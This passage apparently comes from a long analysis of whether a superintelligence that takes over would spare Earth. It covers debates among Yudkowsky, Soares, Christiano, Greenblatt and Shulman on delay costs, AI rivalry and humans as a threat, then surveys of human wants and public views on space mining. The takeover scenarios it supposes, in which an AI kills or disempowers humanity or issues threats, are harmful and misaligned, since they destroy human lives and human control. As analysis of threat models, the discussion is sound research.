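Earth holds a tiny share of the total resources, but it is where the AI starts. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the AI could use Earth's oceans to cool computers and its matter to build the first probes. Reaching the asteroids or the Sun takes time, and more galaxies move out of reach in the meantime.

The energy stored in Earth's life is one of the less important nearby resources. Soares says, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second, so the biosphere would add very little to the energy supply of an AI that already had a Dyson swarm. Christiano calls the biosphere's energy a rounding error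 compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

How much that delay matters to the AI depends on the form of its concern for people. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to each star it gets and a value of w to Earth's survival, then adds these up. At four galaxies a year and a hundred billion stars per galaxy, it loses about 33 billion stars by waiting a month, so it will wait only if w is more than 33 billion. That is a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, but it still requires the AI to value Earth's survival far more than a single star.

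A reader of Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. This AI would delay its expansion by only about ten minutes to spare 8 billion people, because waiting that long would lose it 8 million stars, which are worth as many points as those lives. The reader thinks the AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but it would have to care about people some four thousand times as much to accept a month's delay.

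Christiano's argument therefore works best for an AI that sets aside a small share of all its resources for minor causes, roughly as people and governments do. The bigger the universe, the more resources that AI would have for Earth. The argument works badly for an AI that weighs lives against stars one by one, because in a bigger universe it loses more stars for every day it waits. Either AI could be described as "caring a little", which may explain much of the disagreement about whether slight concern is enough.

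Greenblatt lists other cases in which an AI's slight concern for people would not save them. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay far more than the galaxies lost to it would justify, although it would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. An AI might also want to spare people but never get around to it, as people often fail to do small, easy things they would like to do.

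Competition between AIs is a more serious problem. Christiano thinks that if an AI takeover kills humanity, competition is the most likely reason. Growing a few days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but it can give one of them a much larger share of the resources. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the oceans, it ends up half the size of the other. By sparing Earth, it would lose half of everything it might have had, unless the two can agree to wait together.

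### Humans as a threat

Soares gives another reason the AI might kill people, which applies even if Earth's resources are worthless to it. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might compete for the same galaxies. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to destroy humanity than to monitor everyone closely enough to prevent this, especially since people would try to evade the monitoring.

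The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments. He argued that an AI could assign each human several superintelligent guards, which could also run the humans' habitat. The guards would use little more energy than the humans' own bodies do, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Christiano agreed that the danger from humans would be negligible for a very powerful AI, but he thought a weaker one might have to make threats and carry them out, or might be unable to protect itself without killing most people. The risk to humans is therefore greatest during the takeover and falls as the AI becomes more secure. By the time the AI can reach other galaxies, any people still alive on Earth pose little threat to it.

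In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin doubts that people would die passively as a by-product of industrial growth. He expects them to fight back unless the AI disempowers everyone almost instantly. He therefore thinks the likely outcomes are either relatively few deaths or extinction.

### Whether the AI would care at all

Because the AI would give up little by sparing Earth, both sides agree that a lot depends on whether it cares about people at all. Soares thinks it won't by default. After cars replaced horses, people kept some horses because they enjoyed having them around, and an AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them too. But he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

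Christiano replied that Soares was far too confident about the psychology of advanced AI. He saw many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it, and he knew of no plausible account of AI minds that ruled them all out. He could see putting the chance that an AI would care at least a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. He also thought it fairly likely that an AI would have preferences that were bad for people, rather than being indifferent to them. It might want Earth in particular as a data centre, or it might just dislike humans.

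Soares conceded that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but he doubted that this would help actual humans. People trying to preserve nature might also end the suffering of wild animals, and the result could be quite unlike the nature they started with. An AI trying to preserve humanity might likewise change it and end up with a facsimile.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement. Suppose an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger, if the AI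 cares at all. Hardly anyone would agree to most of these outcomes, so they would be less likely if the AI asked people first, but an AI can care about people in some sense without caring whether they agree.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that takes over would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. The motive need not be kindness; for instance, the AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having spared people. He sees about a 20% chance that a slight motivation would not be enough. After some adjustments, he estimates that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people in about 25% of takeovers and everyone in about 15%. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he expects about half of everyone alive to die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

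The reader who proposed the scoring in lives and stars accepts most of this reasoning but puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Most of that estimate comes from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1% from concern that the AI picked up in training. The reader argues that developers who managed to make an AI care about actual humans would probably also have prevented the takeover.

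All these probabilities are guesses. Estimates of how much an AI would lose by sparing Earth are firmer, because the loss from a given delay follows from well-established cosmology, although the length of the delay is also a guess. Nobody has comparable evidence about what a superintelligence would want. Even by Greenblatt's fairly hopeful figures, an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, so a defender of the indifference view can't treat Earth's survival as a minor assumption.

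### Distant resources as a means to local ends

An AI that cared about only one place could still want resources from the rest of the universe. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint one particular car red. It could keep checking the colour and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue. Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that an agent concerned only with its home planet would have reasons to gather resources across the cosmos. It could use them to calculate better ways of running the planet and to fortify it, even if each addition helped less than the last.

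Olson replies to Bostrom in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. For a home planet, the limit on news from distant probes is also a limit on their usefulness. A flight of distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the 16.6 billion light years within reach (R_max), because light could have gone that far in the same time, and a signal home uses up another R. The furthest galaxy that can still send anything back is therefore at the distance R₁ for which

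$$\frac{R_1}{v} + R_1 = R_{\max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_1 = \frac{v\,R_{\max}}{1+v} .$$

Beyond R₁, a purely local agent gains nothing by expanding. A colony there can't send home a warning or the result of a calculation. It doesn't help with defence either, because an attacker who set out from there when the probe arrived could never reach home. Since expansion uses resources, the agent should stop at R₁ or before.

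At half the speed of light, probes could eventually get 8.3 billion light years away, but they could report back only from the inner 5.5 billion. That makes about 70% of the volume they reach useless to the home planet, compared with about 88% at nearly the speed of light. Whatever the probes' speed, cargo returning at that same speed could get home only from the inner half of the distance they could cover, which is an eighth of the volume.

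Olson adds that an agent would stop at R₁ only if its values stayed consistent over enormous times and distances. If the colonists of each galaxy found their own reasons to settle the next one, the expansion would continue even though the home planet got nothing from it.

People who care only about Earth could also use distant resources to help it. Asteroids could supply metal, and the rest of the Sun's output could power computers that search for cures. Outposts further away could watch for danger. But resources quickly become less useful with distance. Help from a galaxy a billion light years away would take at least two billion years to arrive, including the journey out. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and expects them to live another eighty years, has no use for anything more than forty light years away. Someone who wants Earth to flourish for as long as possible has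 some use for other galaxies, but none for those beyond R₁.

What an AI does in the furthest galaxies can neither help nor harm Earth, which supports the indifference view about those galaxies. But an AI with local goals could still threaten Earth. An AI that only wants a red car, for example, would leave most of the universe alone, but if the car is on Earth, it would want nearby resources most. For people who care only about Earth, that AI could be more dangerous than one that wants every galaxy equally.

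### When Earth-bound values still conflict with the AI

The conflict is most severe if the AI has no concern for people and they can't penalize it for taking Earth. It then uses Earth before more distant resources, and even people with the most modest wants lose everything. The result is much the same if the AI has some concern for people but is racing a rival, or if it decides that the stars it would lose by sparing Earth outweigh human lives.

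If the AI cares just enough to keep people alive, how serious the conflict is depends on what they value about their lives. Someone who mostly wants health and company might be nearly content in a well-run shelter, but someone who loves the forest behind her house would lose it, and a good copy might not console her.

If the AI does not disturb Earth, its climate or its sunlight, people who value only what happens on Earth lose distant resources only as a means to what they value. This loss is close to zero for galaxies, but larger for the asteroids and the rest of the Sun's output, which could be useful within a lifetime. People would also depend permanently on the AI's goodwill, with no resources beyond Earth to defend themselves if it later decided not to spare Earth.

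Shulman told Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the cosmos. Soares granted that many people say so when asked, but guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken. Even someone who cares only about her own family might want more than Earth can supply. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so if humanity survives on a small allowance, nobody can ever grow into a mind as capable as the AIs in charge. People who want an ordinary good life lose nothing by that, but anyone who wants to keep growing without limit is competing with the AI for the same resources.

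## Whether human wants have a limit

WEIGHT is the premise that the fate of distant resources matters enough to be considered alongside nearer concerns. It depends partly on how many people want more for themselves than Earth can supply.

A defender of the indifference view could claim that each person's wants for themselves are limited, that humanity's total wants are limited, or that people's moral aims are limited. Survey evidence is almost entirely about the first claim, which could be true even if the other two are false.

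### How satisfaction levels off

Economists call the extra satisfaction from one more unit of something its *marginal utility*. They usually assume that it diminishes, so that $1,000 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. A simple model makes satisfaction the logarithm of wealth W:

$$u(W)=\log_{10} W .$$

Every tenfold rise in wealth then adds one point. Going from $10,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion, although the second step takes ten thousand times as much money.

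If 8 billion people divided the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, each person would get two and a half. A typical galaxy gives off about 10²⁹ times as much energy as one person's share of the sunlight on Earth. On a scale that adds one point for each tenfold increase in energy, a person's first galaxy adds 29 points. Her second only doubles what she has, so it adds 0.3 points, about 1% as much as the first.

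This model supports the indifference view less than it seems to. It gives every doubling the same value, so gaining a second galaxy is worth as much to her as going from $50,000 to $100,000, which most people would be very glad to do. The model also implies that she should take a bet few people would accept, with a 10% chance of winning a galaxy and a 90% chance of losing 99.9% of what she has, because her expected gain of 2.9 points is larger than her expected loss of 2.7.

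A bounded function fits the indifference view much better, because satisfaction then approaches a ceiling. The satiable party facing a fight in the earlier bargaining example had a function of this kind:

$$u(W)=\frac{W}{W+k} .$$

If k is 1% of a person's share of Earth's sunlight, that share alone gives her 99% of the satisfaction she could ever have, and any number of galaxies could add at most the remaining 1%. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, a 2024 paper on how advanced AIs might behave, gives a practical example of diminishing returns. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The paper calls these returns logarithmic, but they are bounded, since a probability can't exceed 1. If p is one half, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance of success, and a billion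 more add less than 0.1 percentage points.

The ceiling itself may move, however. The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that satisfaction approaches a limit as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class person today is probably better off than anyone could be with horses and nothing else, so new kinds of goods must have raised the limit. In one version of Trammell's model, a person who spreads her total consumption C evenly over L kinds of goods gets satisfaction

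$$U = L\left(1-\frac{L}{C}\right).$$

With 10 kinds of goods and 1,000 units of consumption, she scores 9.9. Multiplying her consumption by 1,000 raises her score only to just under 10, but doubling the kinds of goods raises it to 19.6 with no extra consumption. Trammell finds it plausible that people are already close to the ceiling for today's goods.

On this model, people who lost the galaxies but kept inventing new kinds of goods could still become much better off, though they would need more resources as they did. To stay within 1% of the ceiling, a person needs 100 units of consumption for each kind of good, so her needs grow without limit if the number of kinds does. Whether she would ever need a galaxy depends on what the new goods are. Earth could supply new medicines and new kinds of music, but it could not power a mind that ran on the whole output of a star.

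### A prize for an ideal life

Economics textbooks often state that people have unlimited wants. The psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Each person chose one of eight imaginary lotteries, which all had the same odds of winning and had prizes that rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that the lotteries were meant to keep people from thinking about the long hours, risky investments or crimes it might take to get so much money.

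In a survey that asked people to choose a prize, fewer than a quarter chose the largest, $100 billion. In 86% of the countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, that very few people chose $1 billion, and that the numbers rose again at $100 billion. The survey had two rounds with similar results. In the first, with about 2,000 people, 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese people chose the top prize. In the second, with nearly 6,000 people in a wider range of countries, the share ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia.

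People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Education, gender, social class and a country's economic development made no meaningful difference.

Diminishing marginal utility can't explain these choices. Even someone who would be almost fully satisfied with $10 million would be slightly better off with $100 billion, and the larger prize was just as easy to win. People who turned it down must have thought that the extra money would do nothing for them or would make their lives worse. Some may have expected trouble from great wealth, and others may have thought that nobody should be so rich. Reynolds suggests studying whether views about inequality affected the answers. If they did, some of the people who seemed to have limited wants were expressing a moral opinion about wealth. The prizes were also hypothetical, which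 made $100 billion easier to turn down.

The sums in the survey are also tiny by cosmic standards. For a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, Quartz notes, $1 million comes to $25,000 a year, so $10 million comes to $250,000. If all 8 billion people spent that much, the total would be $2,000 trillion a year. That is about 38 times the output of the G7 economies, which Gioino (2026) puts at $52 trillion in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power. Even if all of that power went into producing the G7's output, and energy use rose in proportion to spending, supporting this spending would take less than 0.5% of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

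The same calculation for $100 billion each gives about 44 times the sunlight that falls on Earth, or one part in 50 million of the Sun's output. An AI could take every other star and still leave enough energy for everyone to live like the richest person in the world, as long as it also left people some of the sunlight that misses Earth. The people who chose $100 billion may have wanted as much as they could get, as Bain and Bongiorno assume, but nobody asked them whether they would have wanted more.

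### The economists' objections

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain describes how some economists replied to the survey that earlier research had already shown wants to be insatiable. They cited the economist Richard Easterlin, who used American surveys from a 16-year period that ended in the early 1990s. The surveys listed ten goods, such as a second car, a vacation home and travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more of the goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

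Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same data. They objected that Easterlin had used selected groups of respondents and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income. With all 11,865 respondents included, about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Only about half wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire for wealth can change within a generation.

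Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. Bain calls this a double standard because the reviewers had accepted the same list when Easterlin used it. His complaint is a fair defence against Easterlin, but the reviewers' objection still matters for distant resources. Someone who has a second car and a vacation home might still want another thousand years of life, which was not on the list.

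A journal editor who rejected the new paper told Bain that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". Bain replied that textbooks should then stop teaching it. Economists can do most of their work with the weaker assumption that people want more than they have now. That could be true of nearly everyone on Earth without implying that they would want galaxies' worth of resources.

### People who are already rich

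Most people in the lottery survey were imagining a fortune they had never had, and actual millionaires seem harder to satisfy. Money reports on a study that asked millionaires how much more wealth they would need to be perfectly happy. About 27% said they would need a 1,000% increase, 25% said 500%, and 13% said they already had enough. Perfect happiness is a higher standard than an ideal life, but these answers suggest that people may underestimate how much they will want once they are richer.

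The same study, *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predicts Their Happiness*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, covered more than 4,000 millionaires in two samples. Only those with more than about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other were happier than less wealthy millionaires, and the differences were modest. Matthew Killingsworth, a researcher at the Wharton School, found that millionaires and billionaires are significantly happier than people who earn more than $500,000 a year, according to Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness* reports that there may be no limit to how far happiness rises with wealth. But happy people may also be better at getting rich, and even if happiness is still rising at a billion dollars, it could level off long before a person's wealth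 amounted to a galaxy.

Easterlin's (2003) argument that a higher income does not make people lastingly happier gives the indifference view some unexpected support. If he is right about both wants and happiness, people always want more, but getting it does them no lasting good. An AI that took the galaxies would then frustrate their wants without making their lives worse.

### Health, intelligence and long life

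People might be greedier for things that are good in themselves than for money, which is only a means. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people to choose their ideal levels of several such things. Their two studies, published in 2018, had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions and 5,650 in 27. The average ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem were mostly between 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first study, more than a third of people chose perfect health, but fewer than a tenth chose perfect happiness, described in the question as never being sad.

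People could also name any IQ they liked. The average answer in the first study was about 123, after the researchers capped the few extreme answers at 228. The question came with a diagram that labelled 100 as average and 160 as "exceptionally gifted", which may have lowered the answers. Hardly anyone would have pictured a mind as far beyond their own as a superintelligence would be.

The median ideal lifespan was 90 years if people aged normally. When the researchers offered an imaginary pill that gave eternal youth, it rose only to 120, and 29.3% of people wanted to live forever. In China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, which the researchers classed as "holistic" cultures that stress balance and change, the median with the pill was 100 years, compared with 150 in the other five countries. The second study found the same two medians for its holistic and other countries, although some individual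 countries had much higher medians, including 500 years in Spain and Peru.

Someone who wants to live for 150 or even 500 years needs no star but the Sun. A perfectly efficient fusion reactor could supply a human body's 100 watts for a trillion years from about 5,000 tonnes of hydrogen. If 29.3% of humanity wanted to live that long, they would need less than one part in a hundred trillion of the Sun's hydrogen. But a person who wants to live as long as physics allows could use fuel from every galaxy, because doubling her fuel would double her lifespan. "Forever" could mean a trillion years or as long as physics allows, and the researchers did not ask people how much they would mind dying after a trillion years.

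### What takes over at great wealth

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the strongest case against relying on people's present wants. They expect advanced AI to make the people who decide how society goes millions or even billions of times richer than today. Such people would soon satisfy the wants that are quickly met, and would spend the rest of their wealth on the wants that are slowest to be met. They may then be left with linear wants, for which each added unit of resources is worth as much as the last.

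Suppose a person gets ln s points from spending s on herself and bg points from spending g on a cause whose value is linear. She does best when the last unit she spends on herself is worth as much as a unit spent on the cause, so

$$\frac{1}{s}=b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s=\frac{1}{b} .$$

If b is one millionth, she spends her first million units on herself and everything after that on the cause. With half a million units she gives nothing, and anyone watching her would conclude that she didn't care about the cause. With a trillion units she gives away 99.9999%. Her gifts to the cause are then worth about a million points to her, and everything she has bought for herself is worth 14. An AI that limited her to a million units would deprive her of nearly everything she could have valued.

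But a person can spend most of a fortune on something she doesn't value highly. Suppose her wants for herself can give her at most 100 points and are soon met, while collecting rare minerals can give her at most one point, which she approaches very slowly. With enough wealth, she spends nearly all of it on minerals because nothing else is left to improve. If an AI took the wealth she spends on minerals, she would lose at most one point out of 101. For WEIGHT to hold, a want has to keep adding a substantial amount of value as resources grow, not just absorb most of the spending.

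Altruistic wants may diminish slowly as a person gets more resources, since someone who has enough for herself can still help others. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that ideological or selfish wants may diminish slowly too. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of herself as possible. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake or fill them with shrines to themselves. These wants are all coherent, but MacAskill and Moorhouse offer them as possibilities and don't estimate how many people have them.

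They also mention wants that depend on rank, such as having more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. These wants may hardly conflict with the AI. If it takes every galaxy, neither rival can have such artworks, but they can still compete over something smaller. The AI would frustrate these wants only if people minded ranking below the AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse look at billionaires to check whether great wealth makes people more altruistic. They put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year assuming a 5% real return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that even vastly more wealth would not raise the share people spend on altruism by much, especially if new technology gives them more ways to spend on themselves.

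The amounts individuals have given away recently vary a lot. The Amazon shares that Jeff Bezos donated in 2026 were worth $629 million, or under 0.3% of his stake in the company (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). If the stake returns 5% a year, that is less than 6% of one year's income from it. MacKenzie Scott gave $7 billion in 2025 and $26.2 billion over five years (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*).

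Billionaires reinvest much of the 94% they don't give away, perhaps to give it away later, to keep control of a company or because they enjoy being rich, so low giving doesn't show that they spend the rest on their own pleasures. They are also unusual, since people content with $10 million have less reason to keep building a fortune once they have it. Their giving is therefore a poor guide to what most people would do with a galaxy, but it is evidence against the idea that wealth reliably turns people into altruists.

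Trammell argues, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that standard models overstate how much people will shift spending from consumption to other things as the economy grows, because the models leave out the appeal of new products. This also suggests that people might take much longer to run out of things to buy for themselves and turn to altruism.

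### From one person's wants to everyone's

Even if most people's wants for themselves are limited, a few people could make humanity's total wants unlimited. One person who wants as many copies of herself as possible could use every galaxy within reach, and some of the people who chose $100 billion may have wants like that. If an AI took the galaxies, most people would still lose nothing for themselves except the chance to trade away any galaxies they might have owned.

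Population growth has a similar effect. Eight billion people could live very well on a small part of the Sun's output, but a population that doubled every century would be 10³⁰ times as large after 10,000 years. It would need more than all the starlight within reach, even if each person wanted very little. Whether this matters to people alive today depends on whether they want humanity to become that numerous, which is separate from how much they want for themselves.

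Moral aims are even further from what these surveys measured. A woman who chooses $10 million for her own ideal life may still think that ending poverty would take more. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help others or tackle social problems, but most of them would still have spent it on themselves, and they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other respondents did. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that scarcity will remain even after AI makes goods abundant, because people will still have to choose between uses of resources, such as training another AI system or relieving hunger. People can care a great deal about that choice even if they want nothing more for themselves.

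Hornsey and colleagues also asked about ideals for society, including morality, equality of opportunity, safety from crime and technological progress. National averages in the larger study ranged from 61 to 82 out of 100, so most people stopped short of the maximum here too. But the researchers asked how moral or safe the participant's own country should be, not whether it would be better to have more good societies. Someone could want moderate levels of everything in her own country and still think it would be wonderful if other galaxies held billions of societies like it. A person's modest wants for her own life don't settle the philosophical question of whether moral value has a ceiling.

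## What people say about using space and its resources

People who want little for themselves can still have views about what others do in space. A woman who would never live on the Moon may object to a company mining it, or to an AI using up a galaxy she will never see. CONCERN, the premise that the fate of distant resources makes a difference by human values, depends on how many people have views like hers. Pollsters and psychologists have asked the public about mining asteroids, settling the Moon and owning territory in space. In the surveys described here, they did not ask about an AI that takes distant stars or galaxies, so the nearest evidence is what people think about places much closer to Earth, and why.

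### Mining asteroids, the Moon and Antarctica

Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting the Planet or Destroying the Universe?*, ran two studies on whether people mind mining in space less than mining in remote parts of Earth. In the first, 4,819 people in 27 countries rated four places where companies might one day mine: asteroids close to Earth, the Moon, the ocean floor and Antarctica. The researchers asked them to imagine that technology had advanced enough for the economic gains to exceed the costs. People then said how strongly they agreed with seven statements about whether to allow the mining and whether the company had any right to the minerals. The researchers combined these answers into an approval score from 1 to 7 and measured negative feelings, such as worry and sadness, on a separate scale from 1 to 6.

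The second study recruited 607 Americans and analysed the answers of the 559 who passed an attention check. Each person read about only one plan, to mine either asteroids, the Moon, or the frozen tundra of Alaska or Siberia.

| Place | Approval, 27 countries (1–7) | Negative feeling, 27 countries (1–6) | Approval, US study (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 4.36 | 3.16 | 5.19 |
| The Moon | 3.88 | 3.46 | 3.95 |
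| Tundra | not asked | not asked | 4.43 |
| Ocean floor | 3.44 | 3.92 | not asked |
| Antarctica | 3.22 | 4.05 | not asked |

In the first study, people leaned slightly towards asteroid mining and clearly against mining the ocean floor or Antarctica. In 21 of the 27 countries, mining asteroids and mining the Moon both scored significantly higher than either kind of mining on Earth. In Japan, however, mining the ocean floor had the highest approval. Average approval of asteroid mining ranged from 3.84 in France to 5.06 in Russia. Average approval of mining the Moon was below the midpoint in 19 countries.

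An average near the midpoint could mean that most people don't care, or that supporters and opponents cancel each other out. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, helps to tell these apart. If everyone had given the Moon a 4, the standard deviation would be 0. If the scores had been spread evenly between 1 and 7, it would be about 1.7, and it was actually 1.70. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people were ambivalent about the Moon, not uninterested in it. Even asteroid mining had plenty of opponents, with about 40% of people below the midpoint if the scores followed a bell curve.

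The same questionnaire asked people for their ideal levels of health, IQ, wealth and longevity, so it was probably part of the 27-country survey of ideals described earlier. If so, people with mostly moderate ideals for their own lives still had definite views about mining the Moon. However, the participants came from online panels that did not represent their countries, and they were reacting quickly to an unfamiliar idea.

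### Why people were warier about the Moon

Psychological distance is one explanation for space mining's high scores. According to construal-level theory, people think about remote things more abstractly, so the possible gains stand out more than the losses and practical problems. This could explain why people preferred mining in space to mining in Antarctica. But if people think of the Moon and asteroids as about equally remote, it can't explain why mining the Moon scored lower than mining asteroids. In the American study, mining the Moon scored even lower than mining the tundra.

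Environmental concern may explain part of the difference. People who thought nature was fragile and humans were abusing it were less likely to approve of mining the tundra (a correlation of −0.39) or the Moon (−0.32). For asteroids the correlation was only −0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. So some people seem to extend their concern for Earth's environment to the Moon but not to asteroids. However, a correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in approval. It also doesn't explain why people would treat the Moon and asteroids so differently when both are lifeless rock, and the researchers had told everyone in this study's Moon group that the mining zone had no people, plants or animals.

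Some people may think that mining the Moon would harm Earth. *Public Dialogue on Space* (Gisborne, Mackie and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops in which 96 people in Great Britain discussed what might be happening in space in 2075. Participants asked whether building on the Moon would affect the tides. They also worried that mining could change the Moon's shape and disturb the positions of the planets.

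There are other possible explanations. Everyone can see the Moon, and there is only one, whereas there are many asteroids and hardly anyone could name more than a few. Asteroids can also be dangerous, so people might not mind if a company took one apart. When Sebastian Fehler and two colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people in the nine countries with the largest space budgets, the search for near-Earth asteroids was one of the two most popular space activities, according to TU Dresden's *Publication in Acta Astronautica* (2025).

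These explanations lead to different predictions about distant galaxies. If people want to protect what they can see and name, or if they worry about the tides, they would probably mind losing an unnamed galaxy even less than losing an asteroid. If they want to keep untouched places untouched, a galaxy could matter to them as much as the Moon or more. No participant in these studies rated anything farther away than an asteroid, so the results are consistent with both predictions.

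A small part of the data suggests a moral objection that applies beyond the Moon. Americans who cared a lot about purity, which the researchers define as a wish to preserve what is pure and sacred, were less likely to approve of asteroid mining (a correlation of −0.23), although they were more likely to approve of mining the tundra. This was the only significant result in ten tests of moral values and space mining, but it was strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

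In the American study, half of the participants read about an American mining company and half about a Russian one, and the company's nationality had no reliable effect on approval. Trust in mining companies was correlated with approval, but less for asteroids (0.28) than for the tundra (0.53). A defender of the indifference view could expect the miner's identity to matter even less for galaxies. But both miners in the study were human companies that would bring valuable minerals back to people, which an AI taking galaxies for its own goal would not do.

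### Who may own space

Most Americans oppose anyone owning territory in space. Vice's *Scientists Surveyed People About Space. The Comments Are Out of This World* reports on a poll of more than 1,500 Americans by the Outer Space Institute, a network of space experts, and the Angus Reid Forum. In that poll, 81% said outer space "should belong to everyone" and that no country should be able to claim control over it. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US voters, also found that 81% opposed letting countries or companies own territory in space. That figure includes 41% who thought nobody should control resources there either, and 40% who would let countries and companies control whatever they extract. Only 18% would let them own the territory and resources they claim first, which is the rule an AI would in effect follow if it took every galaxy it reached.

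Views about resources depend more on the wording. In the poll that Vice describes, 54% of people said that companies should not be able to profit from resources extracted in space, 29% said they should, and 17% were unsure. But 58% of the voters in the 2026 survey would let countries or companies control such resources, and the Americans in both mining studies on average favoured asteroid mining. Some of this difference may come from who was asked or when. But the word "profit" also encourages people to think about rich companies, while the mining studies encouraged them to think about valuable minerals and better technology.

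The British workshops give a better idea of people's reasons. The research company Ipsos ran them in early 2023 for the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. Participants from Wrexham, Glasgow, Leicester and Cornwall spent two full days with moderators and space specialists. One scenario came with two cardboard globes of Mars, one divided equally among Earth's countries and the other in proportion to their land area.

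Gisborne and colleagues report three main views about such divisions. Some participants thought it was arrogant for humans to claim any territory beyond Earth, because it isn't ours. Others thought ownership was essential for progress, since nobody would invest in a mine that someone else could take away. Those in between disliked ownership but considered it inevitable, and wanted countries to agree on fair rules before anyone staked a claim. The organisers designed the workshops to explore people's reasoning, so they could not show how common each view was.

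Participants in all four places suggested an alternative that none of the scenarios had mentioned, in which an international body would license countries and companies to use an area for a limited time. The body could refuse licences for places of scientific value, require licensees to share the benefits and withdraw a licence from anyone who broke the rules. Such a system could work on the Moon, but nobody on Earth could withdraw a licence from an AI that was already in another galaxy.

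Many of the reasons participants gave for opposing ownership of space don't apply to distant galaxies. They feared that dividing up space would lead to wars and give rich countries another advantage over poor ones. An AI that took galaxies nobody could reach would do neither, because rich and poor countries alike would go without them. The belief that space isn't ours to claim still applies. Someone who thinks humans have no right to Mars may well think an AI has no right to Andromeda, though her loss would be an unclaimed universe rather than a human future in space.

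Some participants thought territory should go to whoever was able to use it, so that valuable resources would not go to waste and humanity as a whole would get the largest benefits. An unbounded optimiser could use more of the universe than anyone else, but its use would bring humanity no benefits, so these participants' reason for favouring capable users would not apply to it.

### What governments have declared

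Governments have also rejected ownership of space, at least formally. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred countries have joined, forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or by occupation. It calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires that they benefit all countries. The treaty sets no distance limit, so its principles apply to distant galaxies as well as the Moon.

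The treaty bans appropriation by countries, and an AI that had escaped human control would not be a country. Governments are also responsible for what their companies do in space, which could include an AI that a company had built and sent there. Whatever its legal position, an AI that used galaxies only for its own goal would conflict with the idea that using space should benefit everyone.

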